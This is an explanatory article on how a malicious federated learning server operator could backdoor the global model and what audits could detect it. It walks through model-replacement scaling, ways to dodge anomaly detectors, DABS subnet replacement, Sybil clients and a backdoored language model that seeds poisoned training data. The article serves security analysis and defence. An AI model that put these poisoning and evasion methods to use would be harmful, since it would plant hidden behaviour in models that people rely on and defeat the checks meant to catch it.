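# Detecting a malicious federated learning server that poisons the global model, and what white-box testing could reveal

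## How federated learning works and what each party can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many owners who do not want to share it. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the result. A central server combines the results into the next version of the shared model, called the global model, and the process repeats. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), a paper from Google, introduced the term for models trained on phones. Google has since used the method for word prediction on its Gboard keyboard, and Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri. Groups of hospitals and banks have also built their own systems.

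Federated learning keeps each client's data local, but anyone with administrator access to the server can change the global model, and the clients will assume the changed version came from everyone's training. McMahan and colleagues conceded from the start that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required". Whether anyone could detect such a change, for example by testing the server's software with access to its source code, depends first on what information each party has at each step.

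### One round of training

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, its weights, and training means adjusting those numbers until the predictions improve. Federated training does this in rounds, which Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break into five steps:

1. The server selects some of the clients available at that moment. A phone might count as available only when it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
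2. The selected clients download the current global model and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data, which shifts the weights. The difference between the weights it received and the weights it ends up with is its update.
4. The clients send in their updates and the server combines them, a step called aggregation.
5. The server applies the combined update to the global model.

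In the ordinary version of the method, the last two steps run on a machine that the clients do not control.

The standard rule for step 4 is federated averaging, a weighted average in which a client with more data counts for more. Say that client k has n_k training examples, that the K clients in the round have n examples between them, and that client k returns the value w_k for some weight. The new global value of that weight is then

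w_new = (n_1/n) × w_1 + (n_2/n) × w_2 + … + (n_K/n) × w_K

and the server repeats the calculation for every weight in the model.

For example, suppose three hospitals have 100, 300 and 600 scans, and one weight in the current global model is 0.50. After local training, the hospitals return values of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.70 for that weight. The new global value is the average weighted by scan count, 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.60. The hospitals could instead report their changes, which are +0.10, −0.10 and +0.20. The weighted average of these changes is +0.10, and adding it to 0.50 gives 0.60 again.

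Some systems ignore the data sizes and count every client equally, which here would give about 0.57. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks on federated learning, uses equal weights because a dishonest client could otherwise exaggerate its data size to gain influence. It also multiplies the combined update by a server learning rate, a number that sets how far the global model moves in one round. Identical updates can therefore lead to different global models depending on the server's settings, and a client that does not know those settings could not predict the result even if it had all the updates.

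### Phones and institutions

Kairouz and colleagues distinguish cross-device systems, whose clients are phones or other small devices (up to ten billion of them), from cross-silo systems, whose clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks (typically between 2 and 100). A training round works in much the same way in both, but the systems differ in how much opportunity clients have to check the server.

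A phone sees very little of the training process. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a Japanese-language Gboard model that Google trained over 38 days, in 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, 8.5 million contributed, so the average contributor took part in a little over two rounds. With substantial effort, owners could inspect the program on their own device to see whether it applied the promised privacy protections, but Daly and colleagues write that they were "unable to verify the logic being run server-side". Partly to address this, Google has since put a successor into production for Gboard, in which phones upload encrypted training data and training runs in hardware-isolated areas of Google's servers.

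An institution is much better placed to detect a malicious server. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026), a proof of concept from NVIDIA and several banks, Roth, Tickoo and colleagues simulated five banks jointly training a model to spot fraudulent payments. The average F1 score rose from 0.643 when each bank trained alone to 0.903 with federated averaging. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model both for catching fraud and for avoiding false alarms. The data were synthetic, and the experiment assumed that every participant was honest. A bank in a federation this small can take part in every round, so it can store every version of the global model and compare them. It also has technical staff and a contract.

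Most institutions seem to rely on contracts. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects, all of whom described collaborations under legal agreements. In every deployment, a single trusted entity, usually the client that led the consortium, handled coordination, including aggregation. Kuo and colleagues observe that the contracts add no defence against an attack but give the clients a legal means of retaliation, which they can use only if somebody notices the attack. Still, a hospital could negotiate a right to inspect the server's code or logs, whereas a phone owner has no comparable leverage.

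### What each party holds

| Party | Holds | Does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The training program, the global model in the rounds it joins, its own data and update | Other clients' data and updates |
| Server, without secure aggregation | Every client's update, every version of the global model | The clients' raw data |
| Server, with secure aggregation | The sum of the updates in each round, every version of the global model | The clients' raw data, any single client's update |

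Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. Engineers add it because a single update can reveal a lot about the data behind it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes keyboard models in which certain weights change only if the user typed a certain word, so anyone who reads the update can list those words. The server does not need to read individual updates, because federated averaging requires only the total number of training examples and the sum of the updates after each client has multiplied its own by its number of examples.

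The protocol hides the individual values behind masks that cancel out. The three hospitals' updates, multiplied by data size, are +10, −30 and +120, which add up to 100. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number that one of them adds and the other subtracts. Suppose the first and second agree on 47, the first and third on 12, and the second and third on 85. The first hospital then sends 10 + 47 + 12 = 69, the second sends −30 − 47 + 85 = 8, and the third sends 120 − 12 − 85 = 23. The server adds 69, 8 and 23 to get the true total of 100, then divides by 1,000 scans to get the same +0.10 as before. The real protocol does this arithmetic modulo a fixed number, so each masked value looks completely random. A further layer of shared secrets lets the server finish the sum even if up to a third of the clients drop out.

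All this protects the clients' privacy against the server, but it does not ensure that the server reports the correct result. Bonawitz and colleagues require that the clients learn nothing from the protocol, so a client does not even receive the total. The cryptography also does not cover what happens afterwards. *DisAgg* (2026) describes how the server in such systems removes the masks, converts the sum back into ordinary numbers and combines it with the current global model. An administrator could add something to the model at this stage. Even the privacy guarantee has a weakness, because phones cannot contact each other directly and the server has to pass along the keys they use to agree on masks. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that an actively malicious server could exploit this.

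Secure aggregation also leaves less evidence. *CQSA* (2026), which proposes a quantum variant, notes that bad client updates are harder for a server to spot when it cannot see updates individually. The server is also harder to audit later, because there is no log of individual updates to add up again.

### Why clients cannot redo the sum

A client could expose a false aggregate by calculating the true one, but it lacks the weights it would need. In the cross-silo set-up that *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) treats as standard, the server receives every client's weights in readable form, while honest clients cannot see one another's.

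In the hospital example, the administrator could send out a false average without any one hospital being able to prove it. The first hospital has 100 scans and returned 0.60, and the honest result of the round is also 0.60. Suppose the administrator sends out 0.90 instead. The first hospital can't rule this out, because honest averaging would produce 0.90 if the other two had both returned about 0.93. If the second hospital shares its figures, the first can calculate that the third must have returned 1.20 for the average to be honest. That would be odd for a weight that started the round at 0.50, but not impossible. The hospitals can confirm that 0.90 is false only if all three pool their updates, which would reveal to one another the information they were keeping private.

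Institutions could in principle do this, at least as an occasional spot check, but they may not want to. One of Kuo and colleagues' interviewees, who works on financial applications, recalled that outside clients "really didn't want to have to talk to other clients". It isn't realistic for phones, which have no direct channel to each other and no way to authenticate each other. A phone that joins two rounds out of 3,000 will also rarely receive the model produced by a round it contributed to. The updates may not be kept long either, because McMahan and colleagues recommended from the beginning that nobody store them after use. *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (2022) lists a server that forges the aggregated model among the threats to clients, and its response is verifiable aggregation, in which the server must supply a proof that clients can check.

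### Poisoning, and how to measure it

Poisoning is deliberate manipulation of training that makes the resulting model misbehave. Lesaignoux and colleagues separate data poisoning, in which the attacker alters a client's training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker crafts the client's update directly. In both cases, the attacker acts through a client. An attacker who controls the server can edit the global model itself. Kairouz and colleagues remark that such an attacker can "easily" do any damage that a malicious client can, but they leave that attacker out of their discussion. Dao and colleagues likewise assume a trustworthy server.

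The damage takes two main forms. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, which its users may notice. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, which is a pattern chosen by the attacker. Kairouz and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that works normally except that it labels a green car with a small visual mark on it as a "bird". An attacker can also train the model to label all green cars as birds, so that the colour itself is the trigger and nobody has to alter the picture. In a fraud model, the trigger might be an unusual combination of amount and payment reference that makes the model classify any transfer as legitimate.

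A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Its loss of clean accuracy is the drop in accuracy on inputs without the trigger, compared with an untampered model. If 970 of 1,000 triggered images come out as "bird" while accuracy on normal images falls from 92.0% to 91.6%, the attack success rate is 97% and the loss is 0.4 percentage points. An attacker who wants the backdoor to work without being noticed needs a high attack success rate and a loss close to zero. An untargeted attack aims to reduce accuracy itself, so the attack success rate does not apply.

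Dao and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded when a tenth of the clients in the federation were malicious. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and a server that used plain averaging. A backdoor triggered by a fixed pixel pattern succeeded 58.2% of the time on average over the last 30 rounds of a 300-round attack. After the attack stopped, its success rate stayed above 50% for another 263 rounds of ordinary training. The strongest attack, IBA, adjusts the trigger to suit the model and reached a 100% success rate.

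In that last result, the success rate with adjustable triggers was already as high as 60% before the malicious clients had poisoned anything, because the optimised pattern happened to resemble features that the clean model had learned for the target class. A high attack success rate therefore does not prove tampering by itself. It has to be compared with the rate for a clean model with the same trigger, but a client that has only ever received the server's version of the model has no clean one to test.

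## Who the malicious server operator is and what they can change

A malicious server operator is anyone who has administrator rights on the central server and uses them to interfere with training. Kairouz and colleagues define this attacker as someone with root access to the server, "either by design or by compromising the device". Root access is the highest level of permission on a computer, and a system administrator has it as part of the job, while an intruder can get it by breaking in.

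Kairouz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of operator by how they use that access. An honest-but-curious operator reads the messages that clients send, including their updates, but does not interfere. A malicious operator can read the same messages and also tamper with training. In the hospital example, an honest-but-curious administrator might note that the third hospital returned 0.70 and still send out the correct average of 0.60, while a malicious one could send out 0.90. Nothing on the machine enforces honest-but-curious conduct, and any privacy guarantee that assumes it fails once the administrator departs from the protocol.

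Some researchers assume an attacker somewhere in between. *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) describes a "semi-malicious" server that follows the protocol except when it picks the clients. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning* (Boenisch, Dziedzic et al., 2023) describes an "occasionally malicious" server, which misbehaves in only a few rounds and uses only powers that the protocol already grants it, namely setting the shared model's weights, choosing the clients and adding new ones. A tester who compares the server's code with its specification could miss such an attack, because an attack that uses only permitted operations need not create any difference between the two.

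### Who fits the definition

The simplest case is an employee who misuses legitimate access. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, has publicly accused a former intern of doing this, although the case did not involve federated learning. *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (TechNode, 2024) reports the company's allegation that the intern, a doctoral student surnamed Tian, tampered with an internal model-training project in June and July 2024 because of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed Tian that August and later sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. Tian has repeatedly denied any involvement.

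Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the incident involved 8,000 processors and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) reported that ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated" and said its commercial projects and large models were unaffected. Even by the company's account, this was sabotage that wasted computing power, not a hidden backdoor. If the allegation is true, though, an intern had enough access to disrupt training over two months and did so because of an ordinary workplace grievance.

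Many companies require coworkers to approve a code change before it goes live. Boenisch and colleagues cite research showing that two or three employees are generally enough to approve a change, and suggest that such a small group could collude. An administrator who edits files directly on the server may not need accomplices, because the edit never goes through review.

An outside intruder with root access can do everything a rogue administrator can, and some intruders may also reach lower layers of the machine. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes a report by the security firm Eclypsium on how attackers could change a model's weights through the operating system, the graphics drivers or the firmware (the software built into hardware components). Eclypsium describes a risk rather than an actual attack, and its concern is machines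 that run finished models, but a federated learning server has the same layers. An intruder who controls the firmware might alter weights in memory without changing the server program.

A group of institutions may also hire a third party to run the server. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2026) argues that such a coordinator has no long-term stake in the model and might cheat for money. The coordinator could leave out some updates to save computation, or sabotage them to favour one institution over its rivals. The paper gives no real examples. It also says that cross-silo systems "frequently" use an outsourced server, which doesn't fit well with Kuo and colleagues' interviews, where the coordinator was usually the client that led the consortium. That arrangement is also risky, because a bank that runs the server for its competitors has root access to a model they all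 depend on.

Tampering is harder to define when the operator is a company acting as a whole. Google writes the server code for Gboard, runs the server, distributes the app and decides what the model is for. It can have good reasons to replace the starting model or change the server learning rate, so an edit is tampering only if it breaks a rule that the clients were relying on, such as a promise that each new global model is the weighted average of their updates. A consortium can write such a rule into its contract. Phone owners have been promised much less, and they can't rely on the company's code reviews or access logs, because the suspected attacker controls those too.

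The most important case for white-box testing is an operator who controls the server but not the repository where developers keep and review the source code. This operator can change the installed copy of the program, its settings or the model file on disk without changing the repository, so a tester who examines only the repository would find nothing wrong. Colluding developers might also slip a malicious change into the repository without having any access to the server. They don't meet Kairouz and colleagues' definition of a malicious server, but they could do the same damage. Their change would at least be in the code that a tester reads.

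### Stealing data and corrupting the model

Most research on malicious servers concerns an operator who wants the clients' data, not one who wants to corrupt the model. In Boenisch and colleagues' attack, which is typical, the operator fills a round with fake clients and one real one. The fake clients send zeros or other values that the operator already knows, so the sum reveals the real client's update even though secure aggregation is working correctly. If the second and third hospitals were fake and sent zeros, the total would be 10 + 0 + 0, which is the first hospital's contribution. The operator also alters the weights of the model it sends out so that the real client's update exposes more of the training examples used to compute it.

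*Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on privacy, arguing that even a malicious server is "unlikely to tamper with the model utility" because it has spent computing power on the training and gains nothing from a worse model. This is plausible for a company that plans to use the model, but much less convincing for an employee with a grudge or an intruder, who did not pay for the training. The argument also applies only to attacks that make the model worse overall. A good backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so even the model's owner could add one without wasting the investment.

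Research on poisoning, meanwhile, mostly concerns clients. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026), a study of how well attacks work under practical conditions, still treats poisoned local updates as "the only way" for an attacker to manipulate the global model. As a result, neither group of researchers gives much attention to an operator who wants to poison the model.

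Data theft and poisoning require many of the same powers but leave different evidence. A data thief may need to send only one altered model to one client in one round, and benefits from letting the rest of the training go well. A backdoor is useful only if it remains in the final model that people use. Clients can therefore look for poisoning in the final model as well as during training, while data theft may be visible only briefly.

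### Where the operator can tamper

An operator can interfere at six points, from the model that training starts with to the file that users finally receive.

| Point of tampering | What trace it leaves | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Hidden behaviour in the weights; any surviving pre-training data | Clients in the first round receive the weights; the operator holds the data |
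| Choice of clients | A skewed record of who took part | The operator; clients only if the system shares the record |
| Fake clients | Registrations with no real device or institution behind them | Whoever runs registration; institutions that know the other members |
| Aggregation | A global model that does not match the updates | Anyone who holds all the updates, usually only the operator |
| Different models for different clients | Copies that do not match | Any two clients that compare their copies |
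| Final model | A released file that differs from the last round's result | Any client that kept the last round's result |

Much of this evidence is on the server, where someone with root access can usually delete or rewrite it. Logs are useful against a malicious operator mainly if the system immediately copies each entry to a machine the operator does not control.

#### The starting model

In the textbook version of federated learning, the server begins with random weights. An operator could make this step easy to check by publishing the seed, the number used to generate the random values, so that anyone could regenerate the same weights.

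Many real systems start from a model that engineers have already trained. *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (2024) describes how Google first trains Gboard's language model on its servers with public data, then continues the training on phones with federated learning. The paper reports production experiments on millions of phones that tested whether text written by a large language model could serve as data for the first stage. A phone has no way to check what went into the model it downloads.

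Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning*, tested what happens when the starting model already contains a backdoor. In their scenario, the operator is a victim. Somebody has given a large language model hidden instructions to produce some training examples with a trigger and a wrong label. The attack then has three stages:

1. The operator, suspecting nothing, asks the language model for synthetic training data. Some of the examples carry the trigger.
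2. The operator trains a smaller model on this data. The smaller model learns the backdoor along with the real task.
3. The operator sends the smaller model to the clients as the starting point for ordinary federated learning. All the clients are honest and train on clean data.

The researchers generated 10,000 examples for each of three tasks. They report that 20% of the examples were poisoned, but the instructions they reprint specify 10%. For film reviews, the trigger was a meaningless string of letters at the end, meant to make the model classify a positive review as negative. For news articles, the trigger was an irrelevant sentence, meant to make the model choose the "world news" category. For images, the trigger was a tennis ball in a photograph of a dog, meant to make the model label the dog as a cat.

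The experiments ran for 50 rounds with either 100 clients, of which 15 took part in each round, or 10 clients that all took part in every round. For comparison, other runs started from a clean model and included one malicious client, which poisoned its own training data with the same trigger but did not exaggerate its update to gain influence. The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate, both in per cent, for clients with similar data.

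| Task | No attack | One malicious client | Poisoned starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 100 clients | 89.9 / 22.3 | 89.8 / 65.8 | 89.3 / 99.8 |
| Film reviews, 10 clients | 90.7 / 42.1 | 91.4 / 100.0 | 90.3 / 99.8 |
| News, 100 clients | 91.7 / 1.2 | 91.8 / 7.5 | 91.7 / 93.8 |
| News, 10 clients | 92.8 / 0.7 | 93.2 / 98.9 | 92.7 / 95.6 |
| Images, 100 clients | 69.0 / 8.1 | 66.0 / 6.0 | 65.2 / 74.4 |

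On text, poisoning the initial model worked almost every time and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Its advantage over a malicious client was largest with 100 clients. Every client started from the poisoned model, whereas the malicious client took part in only about 15% of the rounds, and honest updates outweighed its own when it did. With 10 clients, a single malicious client was just as effective.

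The image results are weaker. The backdoor succeeded about three times in four, and accuracy fell by nearly four points. Accuracy also fell by three points in the run with one malicious client, where the backdoor did not work at all, so part of the drop may be variation between runs. The film review results need to be compared with a baseline, because with 10 clients an unattacked model still put 42% of the triggered reviews in the target class.

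It's not clear how long such a backdoor would last in a real system. Li and colleagues saw the attack success rate fall slightly over 50 rounds as training on clean data weakened the backdoor, but the Gboard model that Daly and colleagues describe went through 3,000 rounds. Li and colleagues also argue that the attack evades existing defences, because those defences are designed to detect abnormal client updates and all the clients here behave normally. The argument is reasonable, but their experiments used plain federated averaging, so they did not test it.

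A deliberately malicious operator could mislabel some of the pre-training data directly, without using a language model. Auditors of the later rounds would find nothing wrong, because the clients' updates would be honest and the averages correct. The pre-training program might be clean too. The most obvious evidence would be in the data, because anyone who read 10,000 examples would notice a thousand or more that ended in the same odd phrase and had the wrong label. But the operator holds the data and could hand over a cleaned copy. An auditor would then have to repeat the pre-training on that copy to see whether it produced the same model.

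#### The choice of clients

A phone-based system typically uses a few hundred to a few thousand clients per round, drawn from a much larger pool. Jiang and colleagues point out that even if 99% of 100,000 clients are honest, the operator can select enough dishonest ones to form a majority. The 1,000 dishonest clients could fill a round of a few hundred several times over.

An operator might be able to skew the model even if every client is honest, by choosing which clients take part. Suppose the operator of a fraud-detection system keeps choosing banks that have rarely seen a certain type of fraud. The model will probably be bad at spotting it, even though every update is genuine and correctly averaged. The operator would also have an excuse, because many systems deliberately favour some clients. For example, Oort, a method that Jiang and colleagues discuss, ranks clients by how fast they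 respond and how useful their data seem to be.

A client cannot easily check how the server selected clients, because it would need reliable information about all those the server did not choose. Lotto, a system by Jiang and colleagues, avoids this problem by having clients select themselves. Each client uses a secret key and the round number to compute a random-looking number, along with a proof that it did so correctly. It takes part only if the number is below a threshold, and the other participants check the proof. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, this made rounds less than 10% longer.

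The operator can still cheat slightly, because Lotto invites about 30% more clients than it needs and lets the server discard the surplus. An operator who discarded only honest clients could raise the dishonest share from, say, 1% to about 1.3%. The more serious limitation is that Lotto only keeps the share of dishonest clients in a round close to their share in the whole pool, so it doesn't help much if the operator has filled the pool with fake clients.

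#### Fake clients

A fake client, or Sybil, is a participant that the operator has invented or controls. Kairouz and colleagues warn that a malicious operator could simulate large numbers of them. Boenisch and colleagues report that Google's own researchers once added 189 fake devices to Gboard's training for a research project. An attacker in their position could have done the same.

An operator can plant a backdoor without altering the server's calculations by creating fake clients that send in poisoned updates, which the server then averages by the agreed rule. In Dao and colleagues' experiments, a simple backdoor worked more often than not when a tenth of the clients were malicious. An outside attacker would find it hard to take over a tenth of the phones in a large system, but an operator who can invent clients and choose who takes part can make the malicious share as large as they like.

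Two of the obvious checks miss poisoned updates that the server aggregates correctly. A tester who reads the aggregation code will find it correct, and a client that receives a proof of correct aggregation will find the proof valid. Secure aggregation would also hide the poisoned updates.

The remaining evidence is in the registrations. A consortium of five banks would notice a sixth member that nobody had heard of, at least if the operator had to share the membership list. Phone users don't know who the other participants are, so an outside body would have to confirm that each participant is a real device. Jiang and colleagues assume a registry of clients' cryptographic keys that does not depend on the server. An operator could still get past a registry by buying real phones, though Boenisch and colleagues expect the cost to deter all but well-funded attackers.

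#### Aggregation

The operator can also falsify the average directly, by adding something to it or leaving something out. Suppose the administrator in the hospital example drops the third hospital, which has 600 of the 1,000 scans. The new value of the weight is then (100 × 0.60 + 300 × 0.40) / 400 = 0.45 instead of 0.60.

As with the false 0.90, the third hospital would have grounds for suspicion but no proof. It returned 0.70 and should have counted for 60% of the average, so the other two would have had to average about 0.08 for 0.45 to be the honest result. If the administrator had dropped the first hospital instead, that hospital would have had much weaker grounds for suspicion. It returned 0.60, which happens to equal the honest average, so the result for this weight would have been the same with or without it.

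An administrator could tamper with the model without changing the aggregation code, by letting the program compute the correct average and then overwriting the model file before the next round starts. The code would pass any test, and the change would show up only as a mismatch between the updates and the model clients receive.

#### Different models for different clients

The basic protocol does not force the server to send every client the same global model. An operator could send a backdoored version to one hospital and a clean one to the rest, so the other hospitals' tests would not detect the backdoor.

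When the clients are institutions such as hospitals, sending them different models is probably the easiest kind of tampering to catch. Checking the server's average would require the hospitals to reveal their private updates, but they can compare their copies of the global model without doing so, because the copies are supposed to be identical. Each hospital can compute a cryptographic hash of its copy, a short string that changes completely if even one weight changes, and compare it with the others over the phone. Matching hashes show only that everyone received the same model, which could still be poisoned.

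Phones cannot do this because they communicate only through the server. Kairouz and colleagues mention a public bulletin board, outside the server's control, that clients could use to set up secure channels with each other. An operator could be required to post each round's hash on a similar board. This record would also help against Boenisch and colleagues' attack, where comparing copies within the round is useless because all the other participants are fake.

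#### The final model

Finally, the operator can run the whole training process honestly and replace the model at release. The backdoor then does not need to survive any further training, and no check on the training rounds can detect it.

Institutions can mostly avoid the problem by keeping and using their own copy of the global model from the last round. Qin and colleagues assume that institutions do something like this. In their design, the server's job ends when training does, and each institution then adjusts the model on its own data without sending anything back.

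A company that trains a model on phones may send the finished version to hundreds of millions of devices, most of which took no part in the last training round. A few phones will have received a late version of the model, but their owners are unlikely to have kept it. Even if an owner had kept a copy, a difference between it and the released file would be weak evidence that the server operator had swapped the model, because developers often compress a model before release. To rule out a swap, someone would have to run the exact conversion program on the last round's model and check that the output matches the released file.

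## How a malicious server differs from a malicious client

A malicious server can change the global model directly, while a malicious client's changes have to survive being averaged with other clients' updates. Many defences designed for malicious clients also stop working when the attacker runs the server.

| | Malicious client | Malicious server operator |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the global model | One update among many | Can set any weight to any value |
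| Timing | Only the rounds for which the server selects it | Any round, or the released model |
| Knowledge of the server's defences | Usually has to guess | Can read and change them |
| Data for building a backdoor | Its own real examples | Public or synthetic data, unless the operator is also a client |
| Who receives the tampered weights | The server, which may see only a sum | Every client that gets the model |

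### Dilution and model replacement

A client's simplest attack is to train on poisoned data and submit the resulting update. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) found that this works badly because averaging dilutes the poisoned contribution and the global model quickly forgets what remains. The paper then worked out what a client would have to send to overcome the dilution.

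They write the averaging step, for a single weight, as

G_new = G + (η/n) × [(L_1 − G) + (L_2 − G) + … + (L_m − G)]

Here G is the current global value, L_i is the value that client i returns, n is the total number of clients, m is the number taking part in this round, and η is the server learning rate. Suppose there are 100 clients, ten take part in each round, and η is 10. Then η/n is 1/10, and the new global model is the average of the ten returned models.

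Now suppose the last of the m clients is malicious and wants the new global value to be X. Setting G_new equal to X and solving for L_m gives

L_m = (n/η) × (X − G) + G − [(L_1 − G) + … + (L_(m−1) − G)]

The attacker doesn't know the last bracket, which is the sum of the honest clients' changes. But once the model is close to fully trained, those changes point in different directions and roughly cancel out, so the attacker can ignore them:

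L_m ≈ (n/η) × (X − G) + G

The client trains a backdoored model, subtracts the current global model from it, and multiplies the difference by n/η. In this example the factor is 100/10 = 10.

Suppose a weight is currently 0.50 and the attacker wants it to be 0.60. If a malicious client sends its real change of +0.10 and the honest changes cancel out, the global value moves only to 0.51. If the client multiplies its change by ten and returns 1.50, the global value becomes 0.60. If the honest changes add up to +0.05 instead of zero, the result is 0.605, which is close enough. A malicious server operator can write exactly 0.60 into the model file, whatever the clients sent.

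The factor depends heavily on the server's settings. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also used 100 clients with ten per round for their image experiments, but they set η to 1, so each round moved the global model only a tenth of the way towards the average and the attacker had to multiply its update by 100. A client that doesn't know n or η can raise the factor each time it takes part and check whether the backdoor has appeared in the global model. A factor that is somewhat too small still works fairly well.

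With the right factor, a single malicious client in a single round raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on the main task, and the rate then declined gradually. In repeated attacks on the image model, an attacker with 1% of the clients did as well as one who controlled 20% and only poisoned data. For a next-word predictor trained on posts from about 83,000 Reddit users, eight malicious participants were enough for a 50% success rate. Data poisoning alone needed far more, but the paper is inconsistent about the number, giving 400 in one passage and 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000, in another.

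A client can therefore overcome dilution, but an update ten or a hundred times the normal size is easy to notice. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid detection. The client can scale its update only up to the largest size the server tolerates, or it can train its model with an added penalty for anything the server's anomaly detector would flag. Both require the client to know something about how the detector works.

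A server's operator can also choose when to plant a backdoor, while a client depends on being selected at a good time. In the word predictor, backdoors planted very early faded quickly because the model was still changing enough to overwrite them. Those planted after the first 1,000 of 10,000 rounds tended to last.

### DABS: a backdoor planted by the server

*DABS* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes itself as the first work to consider a malicious server that backdoors federated learning, although Kairouz and colleagues had already mentioned the idea.

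A few months earlier, Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023) had also tried server-side backdoors, in *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*. In split learning, a related method, the clients hold the first layers of the network and the server holds the rest. The server could change the clients' layers only indirectly, through the training signals it sent back. The attack reached 100% success in its best case, on a simple set of handwritten digits, but it mostly failed on harder images and when the clients held more of the layers. A federated learning server has the entire network, so it can change every layer directly.

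DABS borrows a technique called subnet replacement from Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*. An image classifier passes a picture through a series of layers, each made up of many parallel channels, and ends with a score for every class. The attack replaces a very thin slice of this network:

1. The attacker trains a tiny separate network, usually one channel wide, to give an output near zero for ordinary images and a large output, such as 20, for images that contain the trigger.
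2. The attacker overwrites one channel in each layer of the real model with this tiny network, and cuts the links between it and the neighbouring channels.
3. The attacker connects the output of the tiny network to the score for the target class.

Suppose the original model gives a photograph of a cat a score of 9 for "cat" and 2 for "bird", and the attacker's target is "bird". Without the trigger, the planted path adds about zero and the model still answers "cat". With the trigger, the path adds 20 to the score for "bird", raising it to 22, so the model answers "bird".

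The planted path takes up less than 0.05% of VGG-16, a large image classifier, so losing the original channels barely affects the model's performance. The path only has to recognise the trigger, so Sun and colleagues could train it on Tiny ImageNet, a public collection of images, without labels or any of the clients' data.

In the experiment, 100 clients with 500 images each trained a VGG-16 model on CIFAR-10, with ten clients chosen at random per round. In one version the clients had similar data, and in the other each client had images from at most two of the ten classes. The malicious server began replacing the path every ten rounds once the model had stopped improving, which was around round 50 in the first version and round 100 in the second.

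Sun and colleagues compared this attack with three others. In two of them, a single malicious client attacked in every round, poisoning its data in one and making the same replacement in its own copy of the model in the other. In the third, the server made the replacement only once, at the end of training. The table gives the final attack success rate followed by the loss of clean accuracy, both in per cent.

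| Attack | White patch, similar data | White patch, different data | Logo, similar data | Logo, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One client poisons its data | 100 / 1.75 | 0.02 / 5.98 | 12.34 / 1.47 | 13.27 / 5.94 |
| One client modifies its model | 99.92 / 0.93 | 84.08 / 3.28 | 8.89 / 1.24 | 12.55 / 3.64 |
| Server, once at the end | 96.84 / 3.29 | 100 / 0.28 | 99.60 / 7.85 | 99.81 / 0.54 |
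| Server, every ten rounds | 100 / 0.42 | 100 / 0.17 | 99.76 / 0.26 | 99.86 / 0.23 |

With a logo as the trigger, the server succeeded 99.76% and 99.86% of the time, while a client that modified its own model succeeded 8.89% and 12.55% of the time. But with a plain white patch, the same client succeeded 99.92% of the time when the clients had similar data and 84.08% when they didn't. The client attacks' success rates also fluctuated a lot from round to round, so their final figures depend partly on when the experiment stopped.

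The comparison is also unfair to the client because Sun and colleagues don't describe scaling its update, so averaging would have fully diluted it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues got close to 100% with a scaled update in a federation of the same size, although they used a different model and different triggers. DABS is good evidence that a server can easily plant a backdoor, but not that a single client can't.

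The low accuracy loss may not carry over to other models either. When Qi and colleagues attacked several types of network on CIFAR-10, the median loss was 0.24 percentage points for VGG-16 but 9.37 for MobileNet-V2, a much more compact model. On the larger ImageNet, the losses were 1.28 and 13.56 points. Phones generally need compact models, so this technique might be quite noticeable in a phone-based system. An operator could still use a different technique, such as training the model on poisoned data before sending it out.

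### How well hidden the DABS backdoor is

Sun and colleagues conclude that DABS is "difficult to be detected" because repeated replacement lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. This suggests that a client would not notice the attack if it only measured accuracy on its own ordinary data. It would be even less likely to notice if the clients had very different data, because accuracy then fluctuates during training even without an attack.

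But they didn't run a backdoor detector or test any other check that a client might make. A client that had saved the global model before and after a replacement could compare the two versions. It might see that a thin strand of weights running through every layer had changed abruptly, and that many of the weights around it had become exactly zero. This should be easier to see late in training, when the model otherwise changes little between rounds. However, ordinary training would soon start to move those weights away from zero, and a client that is selected only occasionally may not have both versions.

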